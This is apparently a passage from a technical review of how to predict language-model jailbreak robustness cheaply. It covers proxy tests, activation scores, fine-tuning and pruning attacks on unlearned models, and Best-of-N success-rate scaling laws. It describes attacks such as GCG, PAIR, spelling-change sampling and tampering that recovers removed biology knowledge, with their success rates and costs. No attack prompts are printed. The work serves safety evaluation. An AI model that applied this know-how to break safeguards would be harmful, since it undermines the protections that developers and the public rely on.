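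The ensemble's attacker model, Vicuna 13B, is another weak point. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attacks succeed less often as the capability gap between attacker and target widens, and that the decline follows a predictable S-shaped curve. Vicuna 13B would probably achieve very little against a current model. Newer models would therefore look more robust against the same ensemble partly because its attacker is much less capable than they are.

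With some attacks, the relationship may even reverse. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared small models' ASRs with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores complied with fewer direct requests but were more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive, an attack that disguises the request. The paper suggests that more capable models are better at both recognising openly harmful requests and following disguised ones. If so, direct prompting could rank some of those models backwards. None of these tests covers attacks adapted to a particular defence, which Beyer and colleagues also left out.

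### Later studies on other models

Judging by the later literature on proxy tests, nobody has yet repeated the whole experiment on large current models. The closest studies use different proxies, and most of them predict something easier than a search attack.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *N-GLARE*, which compares a proxy's ranking of more than 40 models with their average results on 21 red-teaming tests, containing over 7,000 cases in total. The proxy runs stored conversations through the model without generating text and records how the internal activations change from turn to turn. The conversations are of four kinds: ordinary conversations, jailbreaks, plainly stated harmful requests, and jailbreaks to which the assistant gives an ideal refusal. The more clearly the activations separate these groups, the safer the model should be.

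The two rankings agreed closely within families. Kendall's τ fell slightly as Lin and colleagues added models, but remained statistically significant. However, they seem to have built and tested the final score on the same models, so it could be less accurate on a new model. An average over 21 tests is also a less strict standard than an ensemble, which counts the best of 727 candidates.

The claimed saving in tokens also needs correcting. Lin and colleagues report that the proxy tests use less than 1% of the tokens and run time of red-teaming, but they count a forward pass over an example as one token, regardless of its length. A pass over 500 tokens takes about as many FLOPs as generating 500 tokens. Run time is the better guide because processing a text is much faster than generating one.

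Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, also read a model's activations, whereas a tampering attack would change them. Their method compares variants of a model with a safety-trained original. They subtract the original's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. They then measure how closely a variant's activations point in that direction and convert any drop into a score from 0 to 100, using other variants with known ASRs to set the scale.

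On 18 new variants of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, the score had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 and a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the share of harmful requests the model did not comply with. Those requests were unmodified, so the score predicts the result of direct prompting. Using it to predict the result of a search attack would add a second source of error, because direct prompting is itself only a proxy for that attack.

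The results for Gemma illustrate how a few widely separated models can inflate a Pearson correlation even if the proxy gets the order of similar models wrong. Over the six Gemma variants, the Pearson correlation was 0.994, but the Spearman correlation was 0.77 and 3 of the 15 pairs were in the wrong order. With so few variants, the confidence interval for the rank correlation ran from 0 to 1. One of the Gemma variants used for calibration contradicted the theory, because it had weaker refusal activations than the original but complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6%, compared with 23%).

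After the initial set-up, scoring another variant took 41 to 91 seconds, while testing it with direct requests took 10 to 105 minutes. Most of this advantage depends on how slow the direct test was, since Beyer and colleagues could send 300 direct requests in about five minutes. The comparison also leaves out the work of measuring ASRs for the calibration models and choosing by hand which layers to read. For a team that can batch its requests well, direct prompting is simpler and nearly as fast.

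*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) covers 82 models from 24 providers, including large commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Helm and colleagues predict a new model's ASR on a fixed set of 2,622 jailbreak prompts, using the ASRs of models that respond in a similar way. They send the new model a few prompts, convert its responses into vectors and find its nearest neighbours among models whose ASRs they already know.

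The method was most useful with five prompts or fewer. At 50 prompts, less than 2% of the full set, combining it with the plain success rate on those prompts identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25. But the plain success rate had a weight of 84% in that combined prediction, up from 17% with a single prompt, so a tester who can run 50 prompts gains little from the method.

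Prompts with no harmful content predicted ASR about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the method picks up a model's general style of behaviour. That would be enough to recognise a close relative of a known model, but the method might miss a new version that sounds the same but has weaker safeguards.

### Choosing a checkpoint during safety training

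A developer who trains a model to resist attacks usually saves many checkpoints and has to choose one. Running the ensemble on nine of them would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with 45 minutes for direct prompting.

Beyer and colleagues compared the three proxies with the ensemble on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the model with circuit breakers and tested checkpoints taken after 1 to 300 training steps. The results of all three proxies were roughly linearly related to those of the ensemble. The researchers report in the text that direct prompting had significantly higher rank correlations than the other two proxies, but in the figure caption they describe all three as similarly predictive.

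They also tried continuous adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist embedding-space attacks. The correlations were high again, but there were only four checkpoints, and a random ordering of four models is exactly right one time in 24. The embedding-space proxy also resembles the attack used in training, so the model's score on it could improve faster than its resistance to text attacks.

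Checkpoints from early and late in training are easy to tell apart, because the first few hundred steps can change a model greatly. Neighbouring checkpoints near the end are harder to choose between, because their direct ASRs may differ by one or two successful requests. Picking the lowest score also favours lucky checkpoints. If nine checkpoints all have a true direct ASR of 1%, the chance that at least one of them shows no successes in 300 requests is about one in three, assuming independent results. A developer could use direct prompting to discard the clearly worse checkpoints and then run the ensemble on the best two, which would take about 290 GPU-hours in total.

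Scores computed from a model's activations might give an earlier signal. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards safer answers and, in separate runs, towards harmful ones. In 74% of the runs towards safer answers, one of their activation measures moved before the refusal rate did, by a median of 4.4 steps. They call this score a robust early warning. The evidence is much weaker for harmful responses, because the same measure moved before the behaviour in 45% of runs and after it in 48%.

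A low ASR alone is also a poor criterion for choosing a checkpoint, since a model that refuses everything would score best. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) instead selects checkpoints by the harmonic mean of results on HarmBench and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, so a model must do well on both. The final evaluation uses different datasets to keep luck on the selection tests from inflating the published results.

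## Predicting prompt attacks by tampering with the model

An evaluator who has a model's weights can change the model and see whether harmful behaviour comes back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of such tampering attacks predict how well prompt attacks work on the same model. They also wanted a cautious estimate of how a model would hold up against prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

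### The case for a harsher test

Prompt attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. Che and colleagues compare the problem with structural engineering, where engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load. In their comparison, the extra load is an attacker who can alter a model's weights or internal activations. This attacker can do everything an ordinary user can and more, so a model that withstands tampering should also withstand prompt attacks.

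The argument is guaranteed to hold only if the attacker tries every possible change. Evaluators run only a few attacks, and a short fine-tuning run may not get more out of a model than the best prompt does, so they have to check this by experiment.

Predicting the success rate of prompt attacks is also different from putting an upper bound on it. A test that always returned half the true rate would predict it perfectly, since doubling the result would give the true rate, but the result itself would always be too low. A test that returned 95% for every model would usually give a safe upper bound, but it would not help predict which models are more vulnerable.

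### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Most of the experiments were about unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives 25%. An attack is successful to the extent that it raises an unlearned model's accuracy.

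The five prompt attacks were GCG, an older gradient-guided search called AutoPrompt, BEAST, a modified PAIR and a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks were:

- an embedding-space attack
- a latent-space attack, which adjusts activations at an inner layer instead of the input vectors
- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least
- benign fine-tuning on ordinary text
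- fine-tuning of all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

Every attack was universal, meaning the researchers looked for one prompt or modification to use on all the questions. The run times below are therefore per model, not per request.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
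| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding-space attack | 600 | 600 |
| Latent-space attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (each kind) | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Che and colleagues conclude that tampering is more efficient than the best prompt attacks. That is true of pruning and fine-tuning, but the embedding-space and latent-space attacks take longer to run than BEAST.

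Counting passes also overstates how much compute fine-tuning saves, because each fine-tuning pass processes a batch of long texts. A 16-step run processes 128 examples of up to 512 tokens each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes at most about 3,100 TFLOPs, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. If GCG's candidates are 100 tokens long, its search takes 8,200 to 41,000 TFLOPs. The search then takes 3 to 13 times as much compute as fine-tuning, although it uses 320 to 1,600 times as many forward passes.

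Some of the runs were also longer than the table shows. Che and colleagues state that all fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. A 50-step run could use slightly more compute than the smallest GCG search, but it would still take an H100 about half a minute at most, which is very little for a test of a whole model.

### How much the attacks have in common

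Che and colleagues analyzed 11 attack results for each of 65 models to find how many separate numbers are needed to describe a model's robustness. They used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of the 11 results that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation. The researchers describe robustness as lying on a low-dimensional subspace, and suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, a few well-chosen attacks should be enough to estimate the results of the rest.

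Fine-tuning attacks may account for much of the 89%, though. Che and colleagues centred the results but don't mention rescaling them, and without rescaling, the attacks whose results vary most have the most influence on the components. Fine-tuning results varied far more than prompt results, at least among the best checkpoints, and the main component largely separates fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. Three components could therefore explain most of the total variation and still describe the prompt attacks poorly. Nearly all of the 65 models are also snapshots from eight training runs, so they vary less than 65 separately trained models would.

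Individual prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. Tampering attacks generally had weaker correlations, both with prompt attacks and with each other. Running BEAST may therefore be a better predictor of GCG's success on a model than changing the weights.

### Tampering as a predictor

Four of the tampering attacks had clear positive correlations with the success of prompt attacks: the embedding-space attack, the latent-space attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning. None of them trains the model on the forgotten subject. In a talk about the study, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) singles out pruning as a possible stand-in for prompt attacks unknown to the evaluator.

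A stricter check used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still gave a clear signal. Che and colleagues also tried to predict scores on a different biology test from the institute, after allowing for each model's WMDP-Bio score. Again, only pruning and benign fine-tuning helped much, so a tampering result on one set of questions may be a poor guide to results on another.

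Evaluators usually have some prompt attack results already, so it matters whether adding tampering results improves predictions. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict the success of the best prompt attack from a few other attack results. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time to simulate testing an unfamiliar model. With four results as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the inputs could include tampering attacks. This increased the share of variance explained from about 59% to 69%.

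Part of this gain may come from having more combinations to choose from, since both figures are for the best-performing set of inputs. With one prompt attack held out, the remaining five allow only five sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks allows 330, and the best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the extra attacks add no information. Che and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too low, because the two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, have a correlation of 0.88. Each is therefore easy to predict from the other, while a new attack might resemble neither. Both points seem fair, and it isn't clear from the experiment which matters more.

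Tampering did not consistently help to predict the success of the average prompt attack, as opposed to the best one. A quick prompt attack is probably the better proxy for ranking models by how well they resist familiar attacks.

### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a much better bound. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (one with LoRA, one on all the weights) did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the institute's private attack on 60 of the 65. Because it did worse on the other five, the bound is not guaranteed, and Che and colleagues call it a conservative estimate.

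Their results for the best checkpoint from each unlearning method show how conservative it is. The figures are accuracies on WMDP-Bio, and the last column covers all the tampering attacks.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
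| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The tampering figure is higher in every row, by an average of 29 percentage points. But the methods rank quite differently in the two columns (Spearman correlation −0.16). Circuit breakers, for example, were the second most robust method against prompts but among the least robust against tampering. Eight models are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated, but the last column is a poor basis for choosing an unlearning method to resist prompts.

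The bound from fine-tuning is loose, and an evaluator could get another without running any test by assuming that unlearning had achieved nothing and that attackers could get back the original model's 70%. That assumption would also have covered every prompt result in the table. Fine-tuning gives a clearly lower estimate only for RMU and TAR, and the TAR model had lost so much general ability that it often struggled to write fluently.

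The prompt attacks were also fairly weak. GCG ran for 10 to 50 steps to find one prompt for all the questions, whereas the original version runs for 500 steps on a single request. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Łucki and colleagues in which an enhanced GCG reached nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. In the same work, fine-tuning on just five examples raised an RMU model from 29.9% to 62.4%, only about 7 points above the enhanced GCG. The wide gaps in the table may partly reflect how little effort went into the prompts.

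Feng and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model instead of uncovering what was already there. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors from a dataset that didn't exist when the model came out. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, even though it had no way of knowing the answers. Presumably it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been there all along.

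This objection applies less to some of the results from Che and colleagues. A single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which seems like more than a model could learn in one step. The objection probably also applies less to jailbreaks, because a model that refuses a request may already contain the information needed to answer it.

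### The jailbreak experiment

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was "uncensored", tuned to comply with everything. The fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples of harmful compliance and ran for 2 to 16 steps.

Three components explained 96% of the variation in success. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, all but the uncensored one. But there was no reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. The researchers attributed this to the small number of models. With nine, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one, though there may also be no correlation.

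However, tampering generally did not outperform Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, although the success rates of the two correlated well. Fine-tuning therefore failed as a bound on the success of the strongest prompt attack in the experiment. This result matters more than the 64 out of 65 for anyone using a short fine-tuning run as a safety margin, because it concerns jailbreaks and a capable attacker.

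In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared prompts rather than models and found a related link. Jailbreak prompts that worked better alone also tended to work better when combined with fine-tuning, although the researchers caution that they had few data points.

### A bound that nearly every model fails

If fine-tuning breaks every model, its results can't show which one is safest against prompts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens. It ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. It counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The worst attack on each model scored above 0.74. For models with 7 or 8 billion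 parameters and no special defences, these scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90.

Even the differences that remain may have little to do with safety. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged a score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower mostly because it gave worse answers.

Weakening the attack brings some differences back. Hossain and colleagues also tried a version with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against this version, a defence called Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. At full strength, the attack scored at least 0.82 on both. An evaluator can therefore get a ranking by weakening the attack, but the resulting estimate is no longer cautious.

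Searching for the worst case also uses up much of the GPU time saved. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of eight fine-tuning attacks, or 320 runs per model. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs on open models took an average of 15 minutes on H100s. At that rate, on one GPU each, 320 runs would take 80 GPU-hours, more than half of the 144 that the six-attack ensemble needed for one model. Hossain and colleagues didn't search for the best settings for the embedding-space attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and lists how to choose modifications for worst-case estimates as an open question.

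Measuring a model's internal structure might be faster still. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between one such measure and how much knowledge 11 unlearned checkpoints regained after fine-tuning. With so few checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports strong correlations between the knowledge left in a model's internal representations and the success of later attacks, and proposes measuring this knowledge as a lightweight audit.

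Che and colleagues tested only models descended from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a limitation they acknowledge. Hossain and colleagues show that other families are just as easy to tamper with, but they didn't test whether tampering results predict prompt attacks. The correlations could differ for models with another architecture or training history.

### Models that resist fine-tuning

Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) even for a model whose weights stay private. A developer needs only one model that passes to make this case, so it doesn't matter that most fail.

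O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to producing such a model in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so the models are not derived from Llama. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Testing that resistance is no longer quick, because one run of that length takes about 12 million TFLOPs, or between 5 and 12 hours on an H100 at the usual rates of utilisation, and covers only one choice of settings.

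Passing the fine-tuning test doesn't rule out prompt attacks that supply the knowledge the model lacks, either. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers helped against such prompts, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt.

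## Predicting long attacks from short ones

A tester can also run only the start of a full attack and extrapolate from the results, rather than replace the attack with a proxy test or tampering. Researchers have mostly done this with Best-of-N sampling, because its attack success rate (ASR) rises smoothly with the number of tries.

### Fitting a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR after N tries roughly follows

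−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the kind of input. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line, so a tester can find a and b by linear regression. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASRs of 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000 give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. With those values, the ASR would be about 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000.

When fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text, the formula predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Its predictions of the ASR after 7,200 tries had an average error of 6.3 points for requests shown as images and 2.5 points for requests spoken aloud. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high ASRs.

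### Why the spread between requests matters

If a request succeeds with probability p on every try, its chance of surviving N tries is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. A power law falls much more slowly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the difference by letting p vary between requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

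p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

and its mean is α/(α + β). To get the share of requests that survive N tries, multiply this density by (1 − p)^N and integrate over p. The multiplication only adds N to the second exponent, so the integral has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β. Writing B(α, β) for the original integral gives

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

The formula is simple when α = 1, because B(1, x) = 1/x. With β = 19 it becomes

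ASR(N) = N / (19 + N),

which is 5% after one try and 84% after 100. If every request had the same 5% chance, the ASR after 100 tries would be 99.4%. The table adds a third case, with the same mean but an even wider spread.

| Distribution of p (mean 5%) | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| α = 1, β = 19 | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
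| α = 0.1, β = 1.9 | 5% | 19% | 34% | 48% |

A single-try test can't tell these three models apart, although after 100 tries their ASRs differ by up to 65 points.

For large N, the formula simplifies to

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − cN^(−α),

where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example c is 19, so the approximation gives 81% after 100 tries, against an exact value of 84%. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, and the approximation turns into Hughes and colleagues' power law with b = α.

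The value of α describes the hardest requests. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so further tries add little. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

### How accurate the Beta model is

To use the model, a tester makes n tries on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best for Feng and colleagues uses only α and starts from the ASR already measured:

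predicted ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The researchers tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: random spelling changes, a trained suffix generator, and a reasoning model that rewrites prompts. They ran each attack against two targets, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and scored the responses with two judges, which made 12 combinations. For each combination, they collected 10,000 responses per request and used a random 100 of them to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 tries.

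The predictions were off by an average of 1.7 points, based on the 12 published errors (the paper's introduction gives 1.25). A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of tries, was off by 12 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding. But a request with a 0.5% chance per try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

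Six of the 12 predictions were easy because the true ASR was above 97%, which leaves little room for error. The average error on the other six was 2.5 points, and the largest was 6.1.

The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, failed in two and was borderline in one. The borderline case had the largest error, while the two failures had errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, so the test results were a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

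Much smaller tests did nearly as well. Ten tries on each of 80 requests, or 800 responses in total, gave an average error of about 3 points. With ten times as many responses the error was still about 2.2. (The paper labels these totals as roughly 8,000 and 80,000, ten times too high for the numbers of requests and tries it lists.)

The model also captures changes in the ranking of attacks. On GPT-4.1 mini, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, the suffix generator succeeded more often than spelling changes on the first try. Spelling changes had overtaken it by the 15th try and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000 tries. The fitted α was 0.37 for spelling changes and 0.16 for the suffix generator.

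A tester can also solve the formula for the number of tries an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict that three of the combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 tries. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. When α is small, a slight change in it greatly changes the result. For the suffix generator on GPT-4.1 mini, the formula gives about 22 million tries to reach 95% if α is 0.16, and about 44 million if it is 0.15.

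### Requests that never succeed

Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. It is hard to estimate π from a short test, because a request with a 0.1% chance of success per try has a 90% chance of withstanding 100 tries, but only a 37% chance of withstanding 1,000.

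Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Depth, Not Breadth* when they tested SAGE, a defence that tells the target model to check each request for harm before answering. They disguised 100 HarmBench requests as coding tasks and tried each one 100 times. Every attempt failed for 33 of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 78 on Qwen2.5 7B and 85 on Gemma 2 9B. They then fitted a zero-inflated Beta distribution, the extension that includes a share of unbreakable requests.

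| Target | Measured, 100 tries | Fitted, 100 tries | Forecast, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

All three forecasts for 1,000 tries are impossible because they are lower than the ASR already measured after 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about larger numbers of tries.

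The paper attributes the misfit to a mixture of requests that succeed on nearly every try and requests that rarely do. That can't be the reason on Gemma, where 10,000 tries produced only 22 successes, spread over 15 requests. The measurement may be unreliable there, since a second run with a different random seed jailbroke 8 requests instead of 15. On Llama, a second run gave 69%, so the fit really was poor.

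The fitting method may also be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues chose parameters that matched summary statistics of the success rates, whereas Feng and colleagues' preferred formula starts from the measured ASR and so always matches it. Using this formula would correct the starting point, but the forecast would still depend on an α estimated from very few successes.

### Whether a fixed exponent exists

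Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that Best-of-N doesn't follow a fixed power law at all. His alternative, a trap model, comes from the physics of glass, where particles have to cross energy barriers of random height. In the jailbreak version, the target has to cross a barrier to produce a harmful response. One part of the barrier, A, belongs to the request, and another part, η, changes with each random variation of it. The chance of success is

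p = e^(−A − η/T),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that, where T is the sampling temperature. A follows a normal distribution across requests, and η follows an exponential distribution whose average also differs between requests. Five numbers describe the whole model.

After averaging over the variations, the logarithm of a request's success probability is roughly normally distributed. Extremely hard requests are therefore rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the remaining failures disappear faster and faster as N grows, and the exponent keeps rising.

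Biroli measured the exponent on Qwen2.5 3B with 400 AdvBench requests. It rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, so doubling the number of tries removed about 7% of the remaining failures at first and about 75% later. The exponent can also rise under the Beta model. With α = 1 and β = 19, for instance, it rises from 0.05 after one try to 0.84 after 100. But under that model it should level off at α, and Biroli saw no sign of that.

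He then used results from up to 100 variations to predict failure rates at up to 10,000. The trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the 3B model, the two were equally accurate until fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken. After that point, the difference in ASR is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly any tester would care about. The trap model also made better predictions with a stricter judge, where the difference could matter more because more requests remain unbroken.

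The experiment is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about saving compute. Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 responses per request to predict a run of 10,000. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's input vectors, which requires white-box access. A smaller test with spelling changes supported the same general form of the curve.

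#### Polynomial or exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found two kinds of curve. When they sampled repeated responses to plain harmful requests, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power of the number of tries k. When they first added adversarial text from GCG or AutoDAN, it fell much faster on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, roughly as

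k^(−ν) e^(−μk).

On a stronger GPT model, the decline stayed polynomial even with the added text.

Their explanation depends on how safe the safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains, as in the Beta model. If even the safest request has, for example, a 1% chance of being jailbroken per try, then the chance that 500 tries all fail is at most 0.7% for any request. Strong adversarial text can raise the chance of success per try above such a minimum for every request.

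Biroli suspects that the exponential part of the curve comes from small datasets. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the other requests, the curve follows the hardest request's chance of resisting every try so far, which falls exponentially with the number of tries. With all 400 requests and one of the two judges, his curve became exponential at about 100 tries, and it did so earlier for smaller random subsets.

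Adding requests could distinguish between the two explanations. As the dataset grows, the exponential part should start later if the original dataset was too small, but at roughly the same point if the adversarial text sets a minimum chance of success. Biroli tested this only with his own random variations, so the question is still open for text from GCG or AutoDAN. The answer matters most to someone who wants to generalise to new requests. On a fixed test set, the hardest request eventually determines how the failure rate falls under either explanation, unless that request is unbreakable.

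### How judge errors bend the curve

A judge's mistakes can also create an exponential decline, because false alarms give every request a minimum apparent chance of success, even requests the model will never comply with. A short test contains few of these errors, but extrapolating to a long attack multiplies their effect.

When people checked 500 responses in Biroli's experiment, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts on Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. The main curves for that model therefore largely show what the judge flags rather than what people consider harmful. The trap model fitted the results from either judge, so a good fit is not evidence that the judge is right.

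Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied judges that give different verdicts when asked again. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. Some of the attacks that no longer counted as successes may have been borderline cases, and the test set seems to have had only ten prompts. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the difference. Feng and colleagues also used a temperature of zero, which makes verdicts repeatable but doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

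Checking responses by hand can distort the curve in the other direction. Hughes and colleagues' attack stopped when the judge flagged a response. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though the attack had tries left. This made the attack success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off.

### What extrapolation saves

Cutting the limit from 1,000 tries to 100 often shortens the test by less than a factor of ten, because Best-of-N stops at the first success, whereas Feng and colleagues' fit uses all 100 tries on every request. With α = 1 and β = 19, an attack with a limit of 1,000 tries would use an average of only 76 per request, so the short test would take longer than the full attack. If the short test also stopped at the first success, it would average 35 tries per request, about half as many as the full attack.

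The short test reduces the number of tries more on robust models. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the full attack would average about 580 tries per request, nearly six times as many as the short test. But the tester may have no successes to fit on very robust models. When Zhang and colleagues used spelling changes against SAGE, 10,000 tries produced no successes on Qwen or Gemma.

Proxy tests save much more, up to 1,700-fold compared with Beyer and colleagues' ensemble. Direct prompting takes one try per request, so a test with 100 tries per request takes about a hundred times as long. At one second per try, 159 requests would take less than three minutes with direct prompting and about four and a half hours with 100 tries each.

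In return, the tester gets an estimate of the ASR itself, with a confidence interval, and doesn't need to calibrate the test on other models first.

Repeated tries can also correct a misleading ranking from a single-try test. Biroli's fitted values imply that ASR rises from roughly 20% on the first try to about 85% after 100 tries for Llama 3.1 8B, and from roughly 6% to about 96% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's ASR ends up higher because the requests vary much more in difficulty for Llama. Biroli tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model, so these figures illustrate how a ranking can reverse but don't show which model is safer.

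### Attacks the curve doesn't cover

All of these formulas assume that tries are independent, so the 500th try on a request has the same chance of success as the first. PAIR, TAP and GCG break this assumption because they build on their earlier attempts. Biroli says that his model doesn't describe GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR.

Extrapolation might still work for parts of these attacks. PAIR runs up to 30 separate conversations, and a tester could treat each whole conversation as one try. Similarly, Halder and colleagues let GCG finish its search and then sampled many responses to the resulting prompt. The formulas can predict the benefit of more conversations or more responses, but not the benefit of a longer search.

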